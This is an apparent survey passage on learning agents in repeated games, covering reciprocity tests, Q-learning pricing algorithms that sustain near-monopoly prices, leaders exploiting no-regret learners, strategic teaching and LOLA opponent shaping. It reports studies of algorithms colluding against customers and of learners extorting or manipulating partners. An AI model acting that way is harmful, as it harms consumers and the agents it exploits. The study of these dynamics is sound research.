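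The agents also stop cooperating if they revise both estimates after every round, using the payoff that the other action would have brought against the partner's actual move. Defection then looks better by 1 every time, as it does to a learner that minimises ordinary regret. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found the same contrast in simulated markets. They call updating synchronous when an algorithm learns about all its possible prices at once, and asynchronous when it learns only about the price it charged. They report that, for algorithms that give no weight to future profits, synchronous updating led to competitive prices, while asynchronous updating could lead to near-monopoly prices.

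### Forcing one agent to defect

A high rate of cooperation therefore does not show that agents reciprocate. You can test for reciprocity by stopping the learning, forcing one agent to defect once, and seeing what its partner does next. In a pair of Pavlov players, the partner defects in the next round, and then both return to cooperation. A memoryless agent, whose response difference is 0, is as likely to cooperate as before.

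It is important to stop the learning before forcing one agent to defect. Otherwise the defection gives a memoryless partner −1 instead of 1, which lowers its estimate for cooperation and may lead it to defect. This would look like retaliation, though the partner cannot tell what the other agent did.

The partner has to respond, and the response has to be strong enough to make defection unprofitable. In the running game, this means a response difference above 1/2.

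### The test applied to pricing algorithms

Economists have applied this test mainly to algorithms that set prices. Two competing sellers face a repeated dilemma in which charging a high price is cooperation and undercutting the other is defection. Cooperation harms customers, and economists call it collusion if the sellers sustain it by threatening to punish undercutting.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar products. Each used a Q-learner that could choose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The algorithms remembered only the last pair of prices and had a discount factor of 0.95. They chose at random at first and gradually explored less. Each session ran until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods,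 which often took several hundred thousand periods and sometimes millions.

Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level. The profit above the competitive level was 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, depending on the learning and exploration rates. It averaged 85% in the main set of 1,000 sessions and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

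The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period while the other kept to its learned strategy. For example, a rival charging 1.78 responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The temporary price war made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Calvano and colleagues give two further reasons to think this was punishment. First, after a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point. Second, algorithms with no memory, which could not punish, learned to set nearly competitive prices, and impatient ones did too. At a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit was only 16%, most of which could have come from the limited choice of prices.

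That last result seems to conflict with the high prices that Asker and colleagues found among algorithms that ignore future profits. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the difference to exploration. Asker and colleagues had started their algorithms with very high profit estimates for every price. Such an algorithm tries a price, earns less than it estimated and moves on to another, but it may stop exploring before it has learned that undercutting is profitable.

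The 2023 paper compared this method with random exploration in a market where each unit costs 1 and a monopoly would charge 2. Memoryless algorithms that explored at random nearly always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with high starting estimates settled on much higher prices. Among algorithms that remembered one period, those with high starting estimates charged high prices even when they barely valued the future, and they did not punish price cuts. Those that explored at random charged high prices only if they were patient, and they punished price cuts.

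This is a good answer to the claim that all high prices among Q-learners are accidental. It also makes the Pavlov proof harder to interpret, because the proof relies on optimistic starting estimates too. Still, the agents in the proof learn a strategy that punishes defection, so optimism can lead to reciprocity as well as to accidental cooperation.

### Punishment that deters only the simplest deviation

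Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same kind of market and examined their strategies with learning switched off. They reproduced the main finding. After a forced price cut, the rival almost always lowered its price, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

But the calculated best reply to each rival's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. This is compatible with the result of the forced test, where the algorithm cuts its price once and then returns to its learned strategy, having had little training in price wars. The best reply takes the rival's reaction into account and can keep deviating. Only one pair of algorithms had reached a point where neither could gain by changing its strategy. The other pairs kept their prices high because they had stopped exploring and so never found the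 profitable alternatives.

Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their main sessions, each algorithm's play was a best reply to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step changes. Their own main simulations also used a fixed training time with regular restarts. They trained five more pairs until the strategies were stable, as in the original study. The best reply then gained 10.4%, which suggests that longer training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, though five pairs is a small sample.

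Other tests gave further reasons for doubt. When one algorithm had to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own, just as it did when undercut. This alone does not rule out reciprocity, because the Pavlov strategy also defects after any round in which the two moves differed, whichever player defected, and it can still deter defection. The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because pairs with random tables of estimates returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials.

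Changing partners made the biggest difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. Algorithms averaged 0.67 with their training partner, but only 0.13 with a partner from another pair. Two Pavlov players from different pairs would have cooperated at once. When the algorithms met a programmed seller that kept its price high until undercut and then punished forever, 77% undercut it within four periods. The algorithms had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner.

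Researchers still disagree about how often algorithms learn real punishment. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learner learned to punish a deviation for one period and then return to cooperation, much as Pavlov does, and rivals earned more by colluding with it than by deviating. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a remedy that targets the threat of punishment. By contrast, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers can reach high prices without threats, by repeatedly estimating demand and choosing the price that looks best. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) also finds high prices with two sellers that care only about current profit.

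Data from real markets have not settled whether pricing algorithms sustain high prices through learned punishment or spontaneous coupling. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins at German petrol stations with a single local rival rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits both explanations, since each requires two learning algorithms. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see how the software responds to a deviation.

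### When both agents want the same thing

Some outcomes that look like collusion can arise without punishment or error. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) modelled a financial market with two learning agents. One chooses how strongly trades move the price, and the other chooses how much to buy or sell. Both hold cash and some of the asset, and neither can borrow cash or sell more of the asset than it owns.

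In this model, an agent's expected gain in a round is the expected rise in price multiplied by the amount of the asset it holds. If the expected rise is 1, an agent with 30 units expects to gain 30 and one with 70 units expects to gain 70. Although the agents gain different amounts, the same actions are best for both. Foscari and colleagues proved that agents following noisy gradients of their immediate gains reach strategies that keep pushing the price above its fundamental value, as long as each step brings them closer to those strategies on average.

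They then replaced immediate gains with the long-run growth of each agent's wealth, and the same strategies came out best. Foresight makes no difference here because the agents have no short-run temptation to overcome. The result depends on the agents' holdings adding up to more than zero. In a prediction market, every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and the model predicts no overpricing.

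This market is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. If one agent were forced to stop pushing the price up, its expected earnings would fall in that same round, before the other could respond.

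## What a patient player gains by teaching a myopic one

Two myopic learners influence each other without taking this into account. If only one player is myopic, the other can predict how its partner will adapt and choose its behaviour accordingly. Game theorists call the player with foresight the leader and the player that adapts the follower.

### What commitment is worth

The advantage of leading is easiest to see in a game that isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Alice, the leader, chooses U or D, and Bob chooses L or R. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

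| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Alice plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets 1 more from U than from D, so if she is myopic she plays U. Bob replies with L, and she gets 2. If she commits to D instead, Bob's best reply is R, and she gets 3.

She can do better still by choosing at random. If she plays D with probability *p*, Bob expects 1 − *p* from L and 2*p* from R, so he prefers R when *p* is above 1/3. Alice then gets 4 − *p* on average, so she wants *p* just above 1/3.

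| Alice's play | Bob's best reply | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always U | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always D | R | 3 | 2 |
| D 40% of the time | R | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| D just over a third of the time | R | nearly 3⅔ | just over ⅔ |

The Stackelberg value of a game is the most a leader can get by committing to an action, or to a random mixture of actions, when the follower plays a best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In this game it is 3⅔. The value is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied the advantage of commitment in markets with two sellers.

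Alice doesn't have to announce a commitment if Bob learns from what she does, but she earns less while he learns. Suppose she always plays D, and Bob keeps playing L for *n* rounds before he switches to R. Compared with always playing U, she loses 1 in each of the first *n* rounds and gains 1 in every later round. This is worthwhile if γⁿ is more than 1/2, where γ is her discount factor. Bob can take up to six rounds to learn if γ is 0.9, and up to 68 if γ is 0.99.

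Economists call this building a reputation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), in standard models a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones gets the Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor approaches 1. The short-lived players come to expect the action the long-lived player always takes and play their best reply to it.

### Leading a no-regret learner

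Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get nearly the Stackelberg value per round in a long game against any no-regret learner (one whose regret per round shrinks towards 0). The leader needs to know the payoffs but not the learner's algorithm, and it can ignore the learner's actions.

Suppose Alice plays D 40% of the time. Bob then expects 0.8 from R and 0.6 from L, so each play of L adds 0.2 to his regret. If his regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, he has played L at most 500 times on average. Alice gets 3.6 when he plays R and 1.6 when he plays L, so she averages at least 3.5 a round.

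If she plays D only 35% of the time, she gets 3.65 whenever Bob plays R. But L now gives him only 0.05 less than R, so he may play L 2,000 times, and her guaranteed average falls to 3.25. The smaller margin is worthwhile only in a longer game.

In this game, Alice can't average noticeably more than 3⅔ in the long run, because Bob has only two actions. With three actions, a learner can be easier to exploit. Deng and colleagues give this example, in which the leader chooses the row.

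| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

Many standard no-regret algorithms are "mean-based": they nearly always play the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Against such a learner, the leader can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Middle's total falls far below 0. After the switch to Bottom, Left's total soon falls below 0 too. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner plays Right. The leader gets 0 per round in the first half and about 2 in the second, for an average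 of about 1.

The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned noticeably more over the whole game. But it would have earned 1 more per round by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret counts such losses by measuring, for each action the learner took, how much it would have gained by always replacing that action with another one.

If a learner has almost no swap regret, every action that it plays often must be close to a best reply to what the leader did in the rounds where the learner played that action. The leader therefore can't average more than the Stackelberg value in any of these sets of rounds, or in the game as a whole. For a learner with only two actions, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, so the limit applies to Bob.

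Low swap regret limits what a leader can gain, but it doesn't make learning the best choice. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers two players who both use low-swap-regret algorithms. In almost any game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. But a player who doesn't know the other's payoffs must first discover that strategy. Against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds this takes can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

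The leader's guarantee also fails against several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two no-regret learners adapt to each other in a repeating cycle that gives the leader −1/3 per round. The leader would get 0 even if the learners played the Nash equilibrium that was worst for it.

### Why this does not produce cooperation

Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no dominated action, meaning one that some alternative matches or beats no matter what the leader does. The donation game violates this assumption, and a no-regret learner over single actions almost never cooperates in it, however the leader plays. If the learner cooperates in 100 of 10,000 rounds, even a leader that never cooperates averages only 0.02 per round.

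The result changes if the follower chooses a strategy for the whole repeated game. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies leaders who commit to a strategy for the whole game, and shows that committing this way beats constant defection in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

In ten rounds of the running game, for example, Alice could commit to defecting in the first five rounds and cooperating in the last five. If Bob defects in any of the first nine rounds, she defects from then on. Bob's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. He loses 5 in the first five rounds, gains 4 in the next four and gets 2 in the last, for a total of 1, compared with 0 if he defected throughout. Alice gets 13, compared with 10 from full mutual cooperation.

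The rewards come last because Bob would otherwise take them and stop cooperating. Alice also has to cooperate in the tenth round, when she would rather defect. Without her commitment, cooperation would unravel by backward induction.

### Bully and Godfather

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) tested two kinds of leader against Q-learners. "Bully" always plays the single action that gives it the highest payoff when the follower plays its best reply. "Godfather" chooses a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. It plays its part as long as the follower does, and otherwise holds the follower to the payoff the follower can guarantee itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and Godfather plays tit-for-tat.

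The Q-learners had a discount factor of 0.9 and chose at random in 10% of rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Godfather averaged 2.95 over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds against a learner that remembered its own last action. Bully averaged 1.20, about what two Q-learners averaged against each other.

Against a learner with no memory, Godfather averaged 1.38. Such a learner can't connect a punishment with the action that provoked it, so it can't learn that cooperation brings higher payoffs. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) reports the same difficulty in a simulated electricity network that two users shared. Learners that ignored past play settled on low payoffs because they couldn't represent the benefit of cooperating.

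Bully did better in the game of chicken, where a player's best reply to defection is to cooperate. Two cooperators each got 3, two defectors each got 1, and a lone defector got 3.5 while the other player got 1.5. Bully averaged about 3.4 because the learner gave in and cooperated. Godfather averaged 2.95 against the learner with memory by enforcing mutual cooperation. A leader in chicken can therefore earn more by continuing to defect than by enforcing cooperation, at its follower's expense.

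### Whether the taught player loses

In the donation game, a follower who best-responds to the leader's strategy never does worse than the 0 it would get under mutual defection, because it can guarantee at least that much by defecting. Godfather's follower gained along with its leader. Even the extorter with factor 3 leaves Bob with a payoff of 3/7 per round.

Other games offer less protection. In the game with U and D, committing to D raises Bob's payoff from 1 to 2, but the best mixture lowers it to about 2/3. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives a starker example in which a teacher chooses the row and a learner who knows only its own payoffs chooses the column.

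| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Bottom, with the teacher's true payoffs** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |
| **Bottom, with the payoffs the teacher pretends to have** | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |

With the true payoffs, Top is always better for the teacher, so the only equilibrium is Top and Right, where each player gets 13. With the pretended payoffs, Bottom would always be better, and a learner that reaches equilibrium in every game would have to learn Left. The learner can't tell the two games apart, so the teacher can play as if the pretended payoffs were real. This raises the teacher's true payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers the learner's from 13 to 7.

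Schipper uses this example to prove that no learning rule can have three properties at once: ignoring the partner's payoffs, leading to equilibrium in every game, and being a best reply to itself across those games. If your partner uses a rule with the first two properties, you gain by teaching your partner instead of using the same rule.

A teacher can also gain by varying its behaviour. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, or 0 if that is negative. If both keep giving their best reply to the other's last output, they each settle on 4 units and earn 16. Against a rival that replies this way, a firm's best constant output is 6, which earns it 18 and the rival 9.

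A leader that cycles through outputs of 12, 7 and 5 does better still. Producing 12 units earns the leader nothing, but makes the rival produce nothing in the next period. The leader earns 35 in that period and 22.5 in the one after. Over the cycle, the leader averages about 19.2 per period and the rival 3.75.

### People as teachers and as learners

Some people discover this kind of exploitation. Schipper reports a 2010 experiment by Duersch, Kolb, Oechssler and Schipper in which people competed in a similar market against a program that always played its best reply to their last choice. One participant repeatedly cycled through four quantities.

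There is also statistical evidence that some people teach others. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, started with a model in which everyone only adapted to past payoffs, then added sophisticated players who forecast what others will do, some of whom teach. The extended model described and predicted people's behaviour better than the original, though a better statistical fit is less direct evidence of teaching than observing a player's reasoning.

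People don't always learn to cooperate when a teacher rewards it. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. Some programs were extortionate and others generous, but full cooperation earned people the most against either kind. People cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. By the last three, this had risen to 85% against the strongly generous program, but only to 33% against the strongly extortionate one.

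A selfish learner should have learned to cooperate with both. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they faced a computer, and McAvoy and colleagues attribute it to a concern for fairness. An extorter that does well against a naive algorithm may therefore do badly against a person.

### When myopia is reasonable

Myopia does not lower a player's payoff if its partners can't learn from its behaviour. Schipper found that a learning rule can be a best reply to itself in games where each player only has to rule out its own dominated actions. The single-round donation game is one of these, so a learner limited to single actions loses nothing by defecting against learners with the same limit.

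A large population can have a similar effect. Suppose Alice plays *n* followers in turn in the game with U and D, and each follower gives its best reply to what she did at their last meeting. Playing D lowers her payoff by 1 now, but she doesn't benefit until she meets the same follower *n* rounds later. Teaching is worthwhile only if γⁿ is above 1/2, the same condition as for a single slow learner. With a discount factor of 0.9, teaching is worthwhile if there are six followers but not if there are seven. If the followers also learn from other players, her influence is weaker still.

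This argument fails if a lesson can spread from one player to another. For instance, in a game where everyone wants to make the same choice, a few taught players may persuade the rest. Schipper cites a 1997 model by Glenn Ellison as a case where teaching helps players learn or select an equilibrium, so a teacher doesn't necessarily make a population of myopic learners worse off.

### Which learning rules survive selection

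If learning rules compete, those that earn more should spread. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule that pursues fairness and efficiency. A learner using the second rule tries to raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are similar, and to reduce the difference when they are not.

Such a learner can teach without predicting how its partner will learn. Starting from mutual defection, it occasionally cooperates because this raises the combined payoff. Because it also cares about fairness, its cooperation stays conditional. Cooperation eventually becomes its partner's best reply, so even a selfish partner learns to cooperate. In the running game, most pairs with at least one such learner ended up cooperating, compared with about 6% of selfish pairs. Both aims were necessary, since learners that cared only about efficiency were exploited by selfish partners,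 and those that cared only about fairness got equal but low payoffs.

The learning rule that spreads depends on how long players have to learn before selection compares their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies, selfish learners earned more and took over. After about 60, even a small share of fair and efficient learners could displace them.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) instead lets selection act on how strongly learners respond to payoffs. From time to time, a learner compares its current action with the alternative, holding its partner's action fixed. If switching would raise its payoff by *g*, it switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*g*)). When the sensitivity β is 0, it switches with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs, and when β is high, it almost always takes the better action.

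In the running game, defecting always gains 1, so a learner with sensitivity β cooperates in a share 1/(1 + e^β) of rounds. That is 50% at a sensitivity of 0, 12% at 2 and less than 1% at 5. Its partner's gain from defecting is also always 1, so neither can influence the other. A more sensitive learner therefore always earns more than a less sensitive one would against the same partner, and sensitivity rises without limit. Two equally sensitive learners each earn an average payoff equal to their cooperation rate, so payoffs fall from 0.5 towards 0 as sensitivity rises. Couto and colleagues found the same unlimited rise in most prisoner's dilemmas.

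In many snowdrift games, which have the same order of payoffs as chicken, sensitivity stopped rising at a moderate level. A noisy learner that is cooperating with a defector loses little by defecting, so it often does. Its more sensitive partner then switches to cooperating. The noisy learner would now lose more by switching back, so it is less likely to do so. Its erratic behaviour thus gives it some of Bully's advantage without any foresight. In some stag hunts, where the best reply to either action is to match it, the population split into noisy and sensitive learners, and average payoffs eventually rose.

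The two studies reach different conclusions about the running game because their learners have different choices. In McAvoy and colleagues' study, learners revise strategies that remember one round, so one learner can make cooperation worthwhile for another. In Couto and colleagues' main model, learners choose only between cooperating and defecting. When they could choose between always-defect and tit-for-tat instead, sensitivity could rise without limit, settle at a finite level or split the population, depending on the discount factor.

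## Learning that anticipates a partner's next update

Bully, Godfather and the extorters influence a learner by following a strategy that someone designed in advance. With Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent can find such a strategy itself. Like a naive learner, it improves by small gradient steps, but it tries to do better against the strategy its partner will have after one more update.

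### Deriving the LOLA update

As before, θ¹ and θ² are your parameters and your partner's, and *V*¹ and *V*² are your expected returns. A naive learner tries to raise *V*¹(θ¹, θ²). Foerster and colleagues have the learner raise

*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

instead, where Δθ² is the partner's next update. They assume that the partner takes a naive gradient step:

Δθ² = η ∇₂*V*²(θ¹, θ²).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to your partner's parameters, and η is the step size you assume your partner uses. The step depends on θ¹ because your strategy helps determine which changes would raise your partner's return.

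If the step is small, your return after it is roughly your present return plus the effect of the step:

*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ *V*¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂*V*¹(θ¹, θ²).

The last term multiplies the change in each of your partner's parameters by that parameter's effect on your return, and adds up the results.

The next step is to differentiate with respect to θ¹. The first term gives the naive gradient, ∇₁*V*¹. In the second term, θ¹ appears both in the partner's step and in ∇₂*V*¹. Foerster and colleagues differentiate only through the partner's step, because they want to capture your influence on the direction in which your partner learns. With δ as your own step size, the update is

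θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁*V*¹ + δη (∇₂*V*¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*².

The added term is the shaping term. Its first factor, ∇₂*V*¹, measures how much you would gain from a small change in each of your partner's parameters. The second, ∇₁∇₂*V*², is a table of second derivatives that measures how a small change in each of your parameters would alter the gradient your partner follows. Their product is therefore large for changes in your strategy that turn your partner's learning in a direction that benefits you. The assumed step size η scales this term, and if η is 0, LOLA is the same as naive learning.

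Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, show that whenever a partner updates something in response to an agent, the agent's gradient has the same structure, with a direct term and a shaping term. LOLA shapes the partner's parameters, while their method shapes other players' beliefs about an agent's hidden role.

### An illustration with Alice and Bob

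The following example is an illustration, and is simpler than the games in the experiments. Bob cooperates with probability *y*, whatever happened before. Alice cooperates with probability *q* after he defects and *q* + *r* after he cooperates, so *r* is her response difference. In a long game without discounting, she cooperates in a share *q* + *ry* of rounds, and the average payoffs are

Alice: 2*y* − (*q* + *ry*)
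Bob: 2(*q* + *ry*) − *y*.

Alice's naive gradient is −1 for *q* and −*y* for *r*. A naive Alice therefore learns to cooperate less after both of Bob's actions.

Bob's gradient is 2*r* − 1, so his next step changes *y* by η(2*r* − 1), and each unit increase in *r* raises that change by 2η. Each unit of *y* is worth 2 − *r* to Alice, because she gains 2 from it and loses *r* by cooperating in return. The shaping term therefore adds 2(2 − *r*)η to her gradient for *r*. It adds nothing to her gradient for *q*, because Bob receives that part of her cooperation whatever he does, so *q* doesn't appear in his gradient.

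If Alice starts with *r* = 0 and Bob with *y* = 0.5, her gradient for *r* is 4η − 0.5, so her reciprocity grows if η is above 1/8. Her gradient for *q* stays at −1 however large η is, so LOLA never reinforces unconditional kindness.

Reciprocity can also grow from mutual defection. If Bob never cooperates, being ready to reciprocate doesn't lower Alice's payoff, and the shaping term is positive for any η above 0. Bob starts to cooperate once *r* passes 1/2, but the more he cooperates, the more her reciprocity lowers her payoff. If η is 0.2 and both actually learn in much smaller steps, *q* falls to 0, and they settle at a response difference of 1/2 with Bob cooperating in 60% of rounds. Alice then averages 0.9 per round and Bob gets 0, so she has learned an extreme form of extortion. Bob can't retaliate here because he has no memory.

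The part of the derivative that Foerster and colleagues left out would add η(1 − 2*r*) to Alice's gradient for *r*. At the start this is positive, because Bob is about to cooperate less, so reciprocating would reduce Alice's payoff by less. Including it lowers the threshold for η from 1/8 to 1/10. Added to the naive gradient alone, however, it can't make reciprocity grow, because the sum is minus Bob's predicted rate of cooperation and so is never positive. Zhang and Lesser used this kind of prediction, so their rule would not teach Alice to reciprocate even though she has a memory.

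### Experiments with LOLA

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA learners with memory-one strategies and a discount factor of 0.96. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, the learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, or 0.94 in the running payoffs. When they estimated gradients from samples of play, they played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time and averaged −1.17, or 0.83. Pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02.

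The measure of tit-for-tat seems lenient, because it classed naive learners as playing tit-for-tat about 20% of the time even though their payoffs show almost constant defection. The LOLA learners' payoffs are better evidence that they cooperated than this measure is.

Estimates of the second derivatives in the shaping term are noisy because they come from samples. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games for each update. *DiCE* (2018) introduced a version that directly estimates the return after the partner's step and keeps the part of the derivative that the original dropped. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the official code for this version ran the experiment with a single random seed, and that results varied greatly between seeds. The paper identifies noise in the second derivatives as the main problem.

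Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA learners with naive ones, using exact gradients. The table shows the results converted to the payoffs from the running example, with your payoff first.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **You learn naively** | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.72 |
| **You use LOLA** | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 |

On the original scale, the LOLA learner in a mixed pair got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. A learner earns more by using LOLA, whichever rule its partner uses. The naive learner in a mixed pair earns less than its partner, as Bob did in the illustration, but far more than it would with another naive learner.

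LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament against several older learning methods, including Q-learning. In matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, pairs of LOLA learners with exact gradients reached the equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, 98.8% of the time. Pairs of naive learners never reached it.

### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with neural networks in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent that leaves such a coin alone therefore gives up 1 point and spares the other a loss of 2, as it would by cooperating in the running game. Two agents that take every coin they can reach average 0 points.

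An agent has to make several moves to reach a coin, so cooperation takes more than one action, and the agents' networks have to learn how to move as well as when to reciprocate. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

In that experiment, each LOLA learner could read its partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested learners that had to estimate the parameters by fitting a model to the partner's observed actions, and then used that model in their updates. With estimated parameters, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins regardless of colour.

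These percentages may not be reliable. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original code contained bugs that make the results irreproducible. For example, when both agents reached a coin at the same time, the red one always got it. In a corrected Coin Game, LOLA learners cooperated much less and soon learned to defect against a partner that always defected. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues used the later version of LOLA, different networks and shorter games.

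### What a LOLA learner has to know

To calculate the shaping term, you need your partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. You can estimate the parameters by fitting a model to your partner's observed actions, but you still have to know its payoffs and assume that it learns by naive gradient steps. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LOLA's direct successors have the same requirements.

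Researchers who train both agents in a simulation have this information, but two companies that train their agents separately would not normally share it. LOLA is therefore easier to justify as a way of training agents than as a description of how separately trained agents might learn from each other.

Piche and colleagues state that LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

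LOLA looks further ahead than a naive learner, but it anticipates only one small update by its partner, so *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) calls its perspective myopic. Looking further ahead does not necessarily make LOLA more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues found that it cooperated when it anticipated a few updates but learned to extort when it anticipated many.

### When both learners expect the other to give way

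Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed that LOLA can make both learners worse off. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. One pedals with force *x* and the other with force *y*, and each wants to keep their loss as low as possible:

First rider's loss: (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*
Second rider's loss: (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*.

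The squared term penalises the riders for pushing against each other, and the last term rewards each for pedalling forwards. Naive learners stop when *x* + *y* = 1, because neither can reduce their loss by changing only their own force. The two losses then add up to 0. Any point where every player's own gradient is zero, as it is here, is a fixed point.

LOLA learners go past this point. If the first rider pushes a little harder, a naive partner would respond by pushing less, which would lower the first rider's loss. The shaping term therefore makes the first rider push harder. It has the same effect on the second rider, so neither gives way. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". With a step size of 0.1, the riders settle at *x* + *y* = 4/3, where their average loss is 4/9 instead of 0.

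Removing the shaping term solves this problem, but leaves only the kind of prediction that Zhang and Lesser used. Letcher and colleagues call this rule LookAhead. They proved that it converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. A stable fixed point is the equivalent, for several learners, of a minimum for a single learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, LookAhead learners mostly defect.

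Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, is a compromise between the two rules. It adds the shaping term to the LookAhead update with a weight *p* between 0 and 1, and lowers *p* in two situations:

- If the shaping term pulls against the LookAhead update, SOS limits *p* so that shaping cancels at most a fixed fraction of that update, such as half.
- If the players' own gradients are close to zero, SOS makes *p* very small, so that shaping fades out near a fixed point.

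SOS has the same local guarantee as LookAhead, and with small enough steps it can converge only to fixed points. Over 300 training runs of the tandem game, its average loss was 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it mostly learned tit-for-tat and did as well as LOLA.

Preserving fixed points is sometimes undesirable, because some are bad for everyone. Naive learners also settle into mutual defection, and in the illustration Alice could leave it only because her shaping term did not fade there. Letcher and colleagues acknowledged this problem and, in the prisoner's dilemma, let shaping fade only when the gradients were very small, so that SOS would avoid poor fixed points.

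*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proves that learners can fail to preserve fixed points even when they have correct expectations about each other's updates. The riders' arrogance may therefore not come from LOLA's false assumption that the partner is naive.

### When the same strategy learns in different ways

What a LOLA learner learns also depends on how the program stores the two strategies. Suppose it stores Bob's strategy as a number *z* between 0 and 2, and Bob cooperates with probability *z*/2. He can still cooperate with any probability, but his return is now half as steep in *z*, and each change in *z* changes that probability by only half as much. With the same η, one update therefore changes his probability of cooperating by a quarter as much as before.

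With η = 0.2 and the same starting strategies, Alice's gradient for reciprocity was 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It is now 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she learns to reciprocate less. She could correct for this with a larger η, but with many parameters a single step size can't correct every difference.

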